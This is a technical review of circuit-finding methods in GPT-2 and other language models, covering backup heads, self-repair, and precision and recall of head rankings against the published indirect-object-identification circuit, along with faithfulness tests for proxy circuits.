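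The subtraction removes whatever importance a head already had. Removing the primary heads is also essential, because Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup head can get the same score as an irrelevant head under any method that scores heads one at a time in the intact model.

They tested the method on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with the three name movers as the primary set. Ablating them lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight published backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The table shows how well different scores separated the backups from the other 133 candidates. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing would score 0.5.

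| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best score from the intact model, a gradient estimate | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, with other heads as the primary set | about 0.40 |

The last row is an average over 16 sets of three heads that were similar to the name movers in depth and in the damage from removing them. The method evidently depends on removing the right heads, not just on disturbing the model. The top of its list still mixes many other heads with the backups. Its average precision was 0.557, where 1 would mean that all eight backups came first, compared with only 0.098 for the gradient estimate.

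Gong and colleagues then tested whether the method's top eight heads do the repairing. They removed the name movers but held these eight heads at their original outputs, so the heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the published backups fixed and 0.27 when they held random heads fixed.

Adding the eight heads also made the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues compared how much the circuit and the full model each lose without the name movers, and the gap fell from 0.47 to 0.24. Heads chosen without the subtraction reduced it more, to 0.18.

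A third test gave a weaker result than the paper suggests. Knocking out the name movers and the method's eight heads should have a similar effect to knocking out the name movers and the published backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart, only a little closer than the 1.24 for eight random heads. The full output distributions matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47 for the random heads.

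The evidence beyond IOI is encouraging but modest. Across 12 tests of other head groups and prompts, growth in effect agreed with an independent measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the method's heads completed induction circuits better than random heads did, and in five of the eight they also did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads.

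In GPT-2 XL, a researcher would have to use a proxy circuit as the primary set. If that proxy missed the main heads, the researcher would end up searching for backups to the wrong heads.

### Self-repair in GPT-2 XL

Self-repair is the general name for what happens when other components partly make up for a damaged one. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured it on IOI in GPT-2 XL as part of a study of model compression. They did not choose heads by patching. Each head instead received a "retrieval" score from its attention on 1,000 prompts:

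- half a point if its strongest attention from the last token fell on the correct name and the model's top prediction was that name;
- half a point if its strongest attention from the second mention of the subject fell on the first.

Heads that averaged at least 0.1 counted as retrieval heads. Gupta and colleagues ranked these by how much each one writes directly towards the right name, excluded heads that suppress copied names, and set the outputs of the top k to zero. They then split the result into parts:

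harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is the direct contribution the ablated heads made before ablation, and the harm is the actual fall in the logit difference. The release is how much less the copy-suppression heads suppress the right name. The backup response is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs. Normalisation accounts for a rescaling of the residual stream just before the logits.

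When ten heads were ablated in XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. The backup response accounted for 0.51 of this, release for 0.32, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14 or so. Ranking XL's heads by ablation therefore probably understates the contribution of important heads. The study doesn't show by how much for each head, because 0.97 is the response to losing all ten at once. The backup response is also a net sum, so it doesn't show which heads compensate for the loss.

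Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of scale in two other model families, Pythia and OPT. In Pythia, they compared models at a deficit of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored about 0.12.

Larger models still have backup heads, but these seem harder to isolate. In further tests with deficits of about 0.8 logits, the remaining heads in the largest model had a net response of only 0.07 logits. Yet holding 34 of its responding heads at their original outputs increased the harm by 0.30 logits. Opposing changes in other heads may cancel much of the 34 heads' effect in the net figure, a possibility Gupta and colleagues leave to future research.

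The trend is not enough to predict how much repair occurs in the larger GPT-2 models. At about 1.6 billion parameters, XL falls between Pythia 1.4B, which made up its whole loss in the same tests, and Pythia 2.8B, which made up a little under half. Less repair in larger models would make noising more reliable, but repair is only one kind of interaction, and the low rank correlations in GPT-2 Medium and XL suggest that interactions as a whole do not fade with size.

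### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair comes from "counterweights", components that constantly oppose the signal of a more important one. Removing that signal also removes the opposition, so they say what looks like compensation involves no new activity.

To test this, they varied the important component's signal gradually instead of deleting it. The level λ is 1 for the signal's original value, −1 for its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 for the midpoint. If a component is a counterweight, its contribution E to the right answer should follow a falling straight line:

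E(λ) = own + γλ, with γ below 0

An invented head with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.4 would contribute 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 in the intact model and 0.1 at λ = 0. In an ablation study, it would appear to compensate by 0.4 logits, although its response to the signal never changed.

For IOI in GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the responses of ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the change. The response of head 11.10, a negative name mover, was curved, but it straightened when they also controlled head 10.7.

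The evidence from GPT-2 is thin. When Ahmad and colleagues refitted the lines without the intact run, two of the later heads no longer qualified, and one head that the intervention could not affect now did. They also checked the lines at intermediate levels of λ, but good predictions there show only that the response is smooth. Most of their support comes from a true-or-false task in four larger models, where 68 of 81 small components followed the law and 52 of those were counterweights.

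The XL results support part of the argument. Release from copy suppression, a counterweight effect, made up about a third of the repair after ten ablations. The backup response was larger and could contain other counterweights that Gupta and colleagues' tests for copy suppression did not detect.

For a proxy circuit, the difference matters mainly because many counterweights are visible in the intact model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that removing the name movers changed the noising effect of head 10.7 from −1.25 to 0.27 and that of backup head 11.2 from −0.36 to 0.24. An absolute ranking would place both heads high even before the removal. Backup head 10.2 changed from 0.05 to 0.31, so neither a signed nor an absolute ranking of the intact model would place it high. It could be a dormant backup, or a counterweight whose own contribution nearly cancels its opposition. Either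 way, finding it requires removing the name movers first.

Some heads published as backup name movers don't seem to act as backups. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 resemble name movers, but removing the name movers changed their noising effects by no more than 0.02. A top-k list that leaves them out misses little of the repair, though they still have positive pure effects.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that mean ablation disturbs some heads more than others. It pushed the output of head 9.6 outside the range between its values on the two prompts in 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Two heads can therefore get different ablation scores partly because the ablation disturbed one of them more.

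### Heads that rank too high

If head A detects the repeated name and head B only relays A's signal, noising either head destroys the signal, so a single-head ranking gives both full credit for the same effect. In GPT-2 Small, heads 8.6 and 5.5 have noising effects of 1.21 and 1.08, which add up to about 2.30, but when both are corrupted together the effect is only about 1.79. The joint effect is also smaller than the sum for all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a previous token, duplicate token or induction head.

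A relay belongs to the circuit if "circuit" means the whole route from input to answer. Including it is a mistake only if the study treats the listed heads as the places where the model computes the answer. In practice, when k is small, several heads on one strong route can take places that would otherwise go to heads on another route.

Some heads do general work that almost any text needs. Activation patching excludes these heads if their output is the same on the original and altered prompts, but ablation doesn't. Patching can still include general heads whose output depends on the words that changed. For example, a head that copies information from the previous token does this in any text, but its output changes when a name it copies changes.

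Gong and colleagues checked for this by measuring how far each knockout changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. Every knockout removed the three name movers plus eight other heads:

| Eight other heads removed | Change on unrelated text (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| Published backups | 0.09 |
| Chosen by growth in effect | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.24 |
| Chosen by effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.47 |

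Choosing heads by the raw size of their effect did more damage to unrelated text than choosing them at random. The eight heads chosen by effect size also scored best on the completeness test, so a set that does well on the task may still include general-purpose heads. The check is easy to repeat in Large or XL because it needs only ordinary text and a list of heads.

### Negative heads

A signed ranking drops the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which come last by both noising and pure effect. But their effects depend on other heads in the circuit. Ablating the S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm each does, and ablating the name movers makes 10.7 helpful. A proxy without them would predict the wrong response to either ablation.

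Ranking heads by the absolute size of their noising effects would put 10.7 first and 11.10 sixth. The name mover 9.6 would come ninth, but with a negative sign. A study using only that ranking would describe 9.6 as hurting the task, although it has the second-largest positive effect in the model under denoising.

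## Checking the method on GPT-2 Small, and whether the result carries over

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small is the most thoroughly tested of those published for the GPT-2 family, so a researcher can check a ranking against it before relying on the same method in Medium, Large or XL. To do this, the researcher runs the planned procedure on Small, with the same prompts, corruption, metric and rule for choosing k, and counts how many of the 26 published heads are in the top k.

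### Precision and recall

Two ratios describe the match:

precision = published heads in the list / all heads in the list

recall = published heads in the list / 26

Precision falls when the list includes heads outside the published circuit, and recall falls when the list omits heads that belong to the circuit. Either one is easy to maximise on its own. A list containing only head 9.9 has a precision of 100% and a recall of 4%, while a list of all 144 heads has a recall of 100% and a precision of 18%.

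A random list also has an average precision of 18%, which is easy to beat because the published heads cluster in the later layers. Ten of them are in layers 9 and 10. Listing every head in those two layers doesn't require running the model, yet it gives a precision of 42% and a recall of 38%. Random heads drawn from the same layers as the method's list are therefore a fairer baseline.

Recall can't exceed k/26, so the choice of k limits it before any patching. Suppose a study plans to keep 20 heads in XL. Keeping the same number in Small allows a recall of up to 77%. Keeping the same share, 1.7% of all heads, leaves two or three heads in Small and allows at most 12%. Neither is clearly the right comparison, so it is best to report both ratios at several values of k.

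The table applies them to six lists, with percentages calculated from the published circuit.

| List | Heads | Published heads | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Correlation to Cause*, highlighted heads | 4 | 4 | 100% | 15% |
| Zhang and Nanda, second mention swapped | 7 | 7 | 100% | 27% |
| *Same behavior, different mechanism*, last token only | 14 | 11 | 79% | 42% |
| Every head in layers 9 and 10 | 24 | 10 | 42% | 38% |
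| *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, denoising | 26 | 14 | 54% | 54% |
| *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, noising | 26 | 19 | 73% | 73% |

Totals like these don't show which part of the circuit is missing. A list with 50% recall could contain half the heads in every role, or every late head and none of the early ones. The score should therefore come with a count of the heads found in each role.

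### Four heads described as the circuit

*From Correlation to Cause* reports that its last-token patching "recovers the canonical IOI circuit", but it highlights only four heads: 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 and 10.7. All four are in the published circuit. This is unlikely to be chance, since two heads picked at random from layer 9 and two from layer 10 would all be in that circuit only about 2% of the time.

But 22 of the 26 heads are missing. The list has all three name movers and one of the two negative name movers, but no previous token, duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition or backup heads. It covers only the last step of the procedure, in which the model outputs the remaining name.

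The experiment's design explains most of the gap. Patching only at the last token excludes the nine heads that act earlier in the sentence. The prompts also make the S-inhibition heads hard to find, because each clean and corrupted pair uses different names in the same order, which puts the repeated name in the same position in both. These heads mostly pass on that position, so patching them should change little. Zhang and Nanda found a similar group of late heads when they replaced the first two names and left the second mention alone.

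The paper's hypothesis was written before the experiment was run. It predicted that a small number of late heads would account for most of the computation, "recovering the circuit reported by" Wang and colleagues. It didn't specify how many of the published heads had to be recovered, so four were enough to confirm it. It would not have been confirmed if it had required, for example, half of the 26 heads or at least one from every role.

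The evidence about head 9.9 is strong. Patching this head alone gave a normalised effect of 1.02, slightly more than the whole gap between the corrupted and clean runs, and 0.96 on reworded prompts. But a good result for one name mover is little evidence about the heads that direct it.

The paper also calls head 10.7 a backup head, whereas Wang and colleagues classify it as a negative name mover. Patching in the intact model can't identify a backup head. Precision and recall don't reflect the mistake, because 10.7 counts as correct whatever role the paper gives it.

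### Fourteen heads from the last token

*Same behavior, different mechanism* starts from a longer list of heads. Each of its prompt pairs consists of a base and a donor that differ only in which name is repeated. The paper patches each head's last-token output from the donor run into the base run, averages the resulting shift towards the donor's answer over 1,024 pairs, and keeps the 14 heads with the largest average shift. It treats these heads as candidates for further tests, not as the circuit, but a proxy with k = 14 would contain exactly the same heads.

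| Role | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none |
| Name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Backup name mover | 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.0, 11.2, 11.9 |
| Negative name mover | none | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Previous token, duplicate token, induction | none | all nine |
| Outside the published circuit | 6.1, 9.3, 9.5 | – |

Eleven of the 14 are published heads. Random heads from the same layers would include between four and five on average, so the ranking clearly does better than chance. The recall of 42% also understates its performance, because only 17 of the published heads act at the last token, and two of those push against the right answer. A signed ranking could therefore find at most 15, and this one found 11 of them, or 73%.

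Missing 9.6 is a more serious failure, since it is one of the three name movers. Zhang and Nanda also missed it when they swapped only the second mention of the subject. Later heads may largely cancel its direct contribution to the output. When Ahmad and colleagues varied the signals from 9.6 and 9.9, most of the later heads they measured had the opposite effect. *From Correlation to Cause* ranked 9.6 second by patching the same token position, so the choice of prompts alone can determine whether a main head looks important or drops off the list.

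Heads 6.1, 9.3 and 9.5 may not be errors. The published circuit failed its hardest completeness test, so other heads must contribute to the task. The 79% precision measures agreement with Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the share of selected heads that take part in the task could be higher.

### The exact search

The paper then tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 heads on 2,048 new prompt pairs. It scored each subset by its success rate, the share of prompt pairs on which exchanging those heads makes the model prefer the donor's answer to the base's. It also tested every single head and all 10,296 pairs of heads in the model, so it could not miss a good pair outside the 14.

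No single head had a success rate above 0.073, and no pair exceeded 0.466. The three S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together reached 0.905. The best four heads reached 0.982 and the best five 0.997.

Unlike a normalised effect, a success rate counts an intervention only if it reverses which name the model favours. Suppose the base prompt favours "John" by 3.5 logits, the donor prompt favours "Mary" by 3.5, and each of two heads closes 30% of the 7.0-logit gap. Exchanging one head reduces John's lead to 1.4, which is a failure. Exchanging both puts Mary ahead by 0.7, which is a success. The success rate rises from 0 to 1 even though the two effects are additive. The jump from 0.073 to 0.466 therefore does not prove that the heads interact, but it does show that a low individual success rate is a poor guide to what a head can do in a set.

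The two papers use different measures and different prompts, which also explains how head 9.9 can have a normalised effect of 1.02 in one while no head succeeds on more than 7.3% of pairs in the other.

As a proxy, the three-head set would have 100% precision and 12% recall. It contains no name movers, because they still run and respond to the patched S-inhibition heads.

The finding that three heads are enough also depends heavily on the threshold of 0.9. The best three heads score 0.905, which is above the threshold by only about ten of the 2,048 pairs, and the standard error is about 0.006. Another sample could easily put them below the threshold, which would make the answer four. The paper estimates that certifying by random testing that at most three heads are enough would take a median of 93,916 interventions, compared with a few hundred for models in which the best set cleared the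 threshold comfortably.

Most studies test far fewer prompts and report the best set's score on the same prompts used to choose it. In simulations where the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice led to a false report of success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The chosen set tends to be one that scored well on those prompts partly by chance, so a fresh sample is needed to score it.

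### Six algorithms and a shorter reference list

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes the CircuitKIT software and compares six circuit-finding algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 Small. It reports how many of each algorithm's 15 highest-scoring components are among 15 "canonical" heads. The counts below follow from the paper's recall figures, which equal precision because both lists have 15 members.

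| Algorithm | How it works | Canonical heads found | Precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | Attribution patching of connections, with gradients taken along a path adapted to the model | 10 | 67% |
| EAP | Attribution patching of connections | 9 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | The same, with gradients averaged between the corrupted and clean values | 9 | 60% |
| IBCircuit | Learns which components it can mask | 5 | 33% |
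| ACDC | Removes connections one at a time if performance holds up | 2 | 13% |
| CD-T | Splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows them through the model | 0 | 0% |

Random choice would find about 1.4 of the 15. The three attribution methods do much better, which is encouraging for a low-compute first pass in a larger model. But none of the six methods is plain activation patching of whole heads, so the table has no score for the usual proxy.

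The scores also depend on which reference list is used. Wang and colleagues published 26 heads, while Seth and colleagues use 15 canonical heads that they do not list in the text. EAP's top 15 components are one MLP and 14 heads, nine of which are canonical. If the canonical heads are a subset of the 26, some or all of the other five heads could also be among the 26. EAP's precision against the full circuit could then be between 60% and 93%, and its recall between 35% and 54%.

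ACDC's result is even more sensitive to the choice of reference list. ACDC selects all 12 heads in layer 10, and six of them are in the published circuit, so scoring the same output against the longer list would raise its count of correct heads from two out of 15 to at least six. ACDC still wouldn't be a good guide here, because selecting an entire layer shows little ability to tell its heads apart. Seth and colleagues attribute the poor result to forcing ACDC's variable set of connections into a fixed number of components.

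Of the 15 components CD-T selected, 12 were MLPs, which count as errors when compared with a list of attention heads. Ranking the heads separately from the MLPs would avoid this problem. CD-T's larger circuit also scored well on faithfulness, which is a different measure from overlap with the published heads.

### Retraining the same model

A score on Small is useful for a larger model only if the method behaves similarly on both. One way to check is to retrain at the same size. *Same behavior, different mechanism* repeated its search on five models of GPT-2 Small's size that differ from one another only in random seed. All six models in the table get at least 98.9% of IOI prompts right. The middle columns give the highest success rate for a set of each size.

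| Model | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Smallest set above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 Small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8.7, 9.0 |

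In each retrained model, exactly one pair out of 10,296 clears the threshold. The best single head is four to seven times as successful as the best in OpenAI's model. Calibrating on OpenAI's weights would therefore have underestimated single-head effects in the five retrained models.

The random seed may not explain that contrast, because the five models also learned from a different collection of text and scale their attention scores differently in each layer. Comparing the five with one another avoids both problems. At a threshold of 0.95, three of them need two heads, while the other two need three heads. The required number can also change as a single model trains. For seed 21, it went from two to three and back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

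These differences are small, and all five pairs combine a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10. The rough depth of the important heads seems to carry over better than the exact number. Individual head numbers don't carry over, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it is a coincidence that the pair 8.6 and 10.0 in seed 343 matches two published head numbers. Precision and recall against the 26 heads make sense only for the weights that OpenAI released, so researchers should confirm that they have loaded those and not a retrained copy.

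### Different tasks and harder prompts in Pythia

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared models with two kinds of attention. Pythia, like GPT-2, gives every head its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 has groups of heads that share them. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of performance. Qwen2.5 needed between one and six. The Pythia results are more relevant to GPT-2:

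| Model | Heads | IOI | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts all three models know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |

Venkatesh describes circuits in models with standard attention as spread over tens to hundreds of heads. That fits most of the induction and factual recall results, but not IOI, where two to five removals were enough. The 160M model could not do the induction task, so its induction figure means little. The number of removals also doesn't measure the size of a circuit, since a circuit with 26 heads can fail after losing two. A figure of 135 out of 144 heads mostly shows that the method failed to localise factual recall.

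A value of k that works for IOI in GPT-2 Small may be far too low for another task, even in the same model. In Pythia 1.4B, breaking induction took 11 times as many removals as breaking IOI.

The results also varied with the difficulty of the facts, though Venkatesh tested this only for factual recall. The facts that all three Pythia models know are presumably easier than those that only the larger ones know. In Pythia 6.9B, four removals cut performance by 80% on the 357 facts it knows, but it took 93 to do the same on the 84 shared facts. An 80% loss on 357 facts leaves about 71 correct, so the facts the model still recalls could be almost entirely easy ones. The most important heads also changed. A study should therefore calibrate on prompts about as hard for Small as its main prompts are for the larger model.

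Role checks can also fail to carry over. Xu found that removing the heads that attended most to the indirect object in Pythia 1B raised accuracy, which suggests that a head that looks like a name mover in XL may not act like one.

### The same kinds of heads across sizes

The best evidence that something carries over comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They traced circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They scored connections with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

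For IOI, they worked out the circuit in Pythia 160M by hand, following the method of Wang and colleagues. They found name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and copy suppression heads, which lower the score of names already in the text. They then used path patching to measure how much of the effect at each step passes through the expected heads. In the models from 160M to 2.8B, these heads generally carried more than 50% of the effect at each step, and the name movers and copy suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the effect on the output.

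The match was not perfect, since Pythia 160M's circuit lacks the duplicate token heads found in the larger models. The measures also favour finding a familiar algorithm, because they test for steps the researchers already knew from smaller models. A score of 50% means the larger models might also use other routes.

The types of heads persisted even as individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one after about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm stays stable while different heads carry it out. A researcher choosing proxy heads in XL could therefore reasonably look for S-inhibition heads and name movers, but couldn't use the results from Small to predict which heads they will be.

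Copy suppression heads can have effects of opposite sign in different models. In GPT-2 Small, they lower the score of the correct name and hurt performance. In Pythia, they mostly lower the score of the wrong name and help, as Merullo and colleagues also found for head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium. A signed ranking would leave these heads out in Small but could put them near the top in Medium, so even a perfect description of the method's errors on Small would be wrong about them in Medium.

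Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models tend to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.72 for IOI and for subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. These correlations are based on very few models. If they used all six Pythia sizes in the range, a correlation of 0.72 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It is plausible that circuits grow with model size, but the correlations are too uncertain to use for choosing k for GPT-2 XL.

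*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports 3 to 11 induction heads in models from 124 million to 1 billion parameters, with no clear growth as models get larger. This seems to conflict with the result from Tigges and colleagues, but they count every attention head and MLP in the circuit for a task, not only induction heads. A larger model could have a similar number of induction heads and still use more components overall.

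### Short lists in larger models

*Same behavior, different mechanism* tests single-head rankings at scale more directly. In seven instruction-tuned models, it ranked every head by its effect on 256 prompt pairs and kept the top 32, or 24 in the largest model. It then searched those heads for small sets that could redirect the answer, and tested the best sets on fresh prompts. The ranges below give the possible sizes of the smallest set with a success rate above 0.9. The exact sizes are unknown because the checks ruled out only some of the smaller sets.

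| Model | Heads in total | Heads needed on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 480 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 3 to 4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 3 to 5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 768 | 2 to 4 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 1,280 | 2 to 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 576 | 3 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 2 to 7 |

Granite has slightly more heads than GPT-2 XL, yet a set of at most four of its top 32 heads redirected the answer on 92% of fresh pairs. This is good evidence that single-head patching can produce a useful shortlist in a model of XL's size. It doesn't show whether all 32 heads belong to the circuit or how many others the ranking missed. None of these models has a reference circuit for the task, so nobody can calculate precision or recall for them. The exchange also happened only at the last token, with the rest of the model running, which is the setting where a short list is most likely to work.

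### How far to trust a score from Small

How well scores carry over from GPT-2 Small to other models can depend on the test. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG with the same settings on IOI in six models. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with values from the corrupted run, the circuit recovered all of the behaviour in GPT-2 Small and at least 91% in the other five. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the score was 0.70 in GPT-2 Small, 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.00 in Phi-2. The high patching scores are less impressive than they look because the circuits seem to include most of the model. The Llama-3.2-1B circuit, for example, kept 371 of 528 components.

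The available comparisons within the GPT-2 family are evidence against applying numbers from Small to the larger models. Andersen and colleagues' full search kept about nine times as many heads for IOI in Large as in Small, and the noising and denoising rankings in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* agreed much less in Medium than in Small. So a recall of 73% in Small doesn't justify claiming that a list of top-ranked heads from XL contains about 73% of XL's circuit.

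A poor score on GPT-2 Small is more informative than a good one. If a method misses all the S-inhibition heads in Small because of its prompts or token positions, the same design will probably miss similar heads in XL. A good score shows that the code works and that the design can detect each type of head in at least one model. The method could still fail in XL if the same function is spread over more heads, each with an effect too small to rank near the top.

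A researcher can also check the method on GPT-2 Medium, where Merullo and colleagues name the heads involved in IOI and their roles. Scoring the same ranking against their list shows whether precision or recall drops from Small to Medium. This comparison is weaker than the one in Small because their list also comes from a patching ranking with a cut-off, and two patching methods can miss the same heads.

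## Testing a proxy in the larger model itself

GPT-2 Large and XL have no reference circuit to compare a proxy with, but a researcher can still measure what the proxy's heads do as a set. The five tests, from least to most demanding, are patching all k heads together, disabling everything outside the proxy, disabling the proxy, repeating the ranking under other conditions, and tracing the connections between the heads. Each test should use prompts that played no part in choosing the heads.

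### Patching the heads together

A ranking scores each head alone. The simplest check is to patch all k heads into the corrupted run at once, then do the same with random sets of k heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* did this for a behaviour it calls a flip: a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, but switches to a wrong option when the prompt hints at it ("I think the answer is B"). The paper patched each head at the last token with its output from the prompt without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many flips they reversed. It then patched the top heads together on other flips:

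| Model | Flips reversed by top 8 heads | Flips reversed by top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Eight random heads reversed only 2% to 5% of flips on average, and 16 random heads reversed 3% to 8%. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, not many fewer than GPT-2 XL, so a very short list can control a behaviour in a model with about that many heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight heads easily beat random heads but still left more than half of the flips in place, so beating random heads is not enough. Testing two values of k also helps, because eight more heads added almost nothing in Llama but 19 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B, where the shorter list was clearly too short.

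The paper did not fully separate the flips used to choose heads from those used to test them. In Llama, two of every ten test flips had also been used to choose the heads. In Gemma-2-2B, a set of seven heads reversed 89% of the flips used to choose it and 80% of new ones. This gap gives an idea of how much reusing prompts can inflate a proxy's measured success.

The random sets had the same number of heads as the proxy, but the paper doesn't describe them as matched by layer. Layer matters, because just three random heads from the circuit's own layers in Gemma-2-2B reversed 13% of flips. In the four models above, the random set also changed with every flip, which gives a fair average but doesn't show how well the best single set might do. With 30 fixed sets of seven heads in Gemma-2-2B, the average set reversed 4% of flips and the best reversed 29%.

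A better control for XL is a group of 29 random sets, each made by replacing every proxy head with a random head from the same layer that isn't in the proxy. If at least one random set in ten were as good as the proxy, the chance that all 29 would do worse would be at most 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. With 500 prompts, the proxy and its controls take 30 × 500 = 15,000 patched runs, 2.5% of the 600,000 in the original sweep.

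Like any denoising test, this one favours late heads, so a proxy can pass it without including the heads that act earlier in the circuit. *Many Biases, One Circuit* describes "reader" heads, which attend to the letter of the suggested option, and "writer" heads, which act on the answer. It lists a total of nine readers across Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and only one is among the top eight heads of its model. The other eight had almost no effect when patched alone.

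### A donor with different words

Patching random heads tests whether the choice of heads matters. To test what information the chosen heads carry, one can patch in their activations from a shuffled-token donor. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses the shuffled-token control on a task where every example has three tokens that follow a rule, such as "the third token repeats the first", and the model must complete the last example.

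With one example in the prompt, models often fail. The paper takes activations from a donor prompt with ten examples, one of which is the target's own, and patches them into the one-example prompt. A shuffled donor follows the same rule and also has ten examples, but shares no tokens with the target. The table gives accuracy when the paper patched the heads that it believes carry the rule:

| Model | No patch | Random heads | Matched donor | Shuffled donor |
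|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.0% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5% | 66.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 30.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama, the shuffled donor worked as well as the matched one, so these heads seem to carry the rule rather than the particular tokens. With the shuffled donor, 69% of the improvement remained in Gemma and 52% in Qwen, which suggests that the heads in those models carry some of both.

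Under the standard in the paper's appendix, an effect counts as the circuit's only if a matched donor beats both controls. Llama's result would fail that standard, although the main text presents it as evidence of an abstract rule. The shuffled donor is more useful for identifying the kind of information involved than as a pass-or-fail test.

For IOI, a shuffled donor would keep the sentence structure and the position of the repeated name but use two different names. Heads that pass on position, like the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, should still redirect the answer, but name movers should not, because they would copy a name that is not in the target sentence.

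### Running the model on the proxy alone

The second test keeps the k heads running and replaces the output of every other head with an average or with its value from a corrupted prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) puts the result on the same scale as a normalised patching effect, where 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the full model on clean prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the full model had a logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.0 would have a faithfulness of (3.0 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or 79%.

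This is a much harder test than joint patching. Miller and colleagues point out that when clean activations are patched into a corrupted run, the clean signal can reach the circuit through parts of the model outside it. When everything outside the circuit has corrupted values, the signal has to travel through the circuit. A proxy of late heads will often pass joint patching but fail this test. With accelerated path patching, Andersen and colleagues needed 23 to 92 heads in Large to score between 54% and 84% on a similar test, so a 20-head proxy in XL could easily fall short.

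Random sets of the same size are a weak comparison, since 20 random heads will do almost nothing with the other 1,180 disabled. Shi and colleagues suggest making the comparison harder by enlarging the random circuits. The useful measure of a proxy is how many random heads are needed to match it.

### The right heads do not guarantee a faithful circuit

This test is still necessary when a proxy overlaps heavily with a known circuit, as Hanna and colleagues show. They used EAP, the gradient-based method that scores connections, to find circuits in GPT-2 Small. The smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the published circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for greater-than reached 51%.

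A circuit can contain the right components and still lack a connection that everything else depends on. On subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP missed the connection from the input to the first MLP, and its circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections. A list of heads keeps all the connections between those heads, so it can't fail in exactly this way, but omitting one essential head could cause a similar failure.

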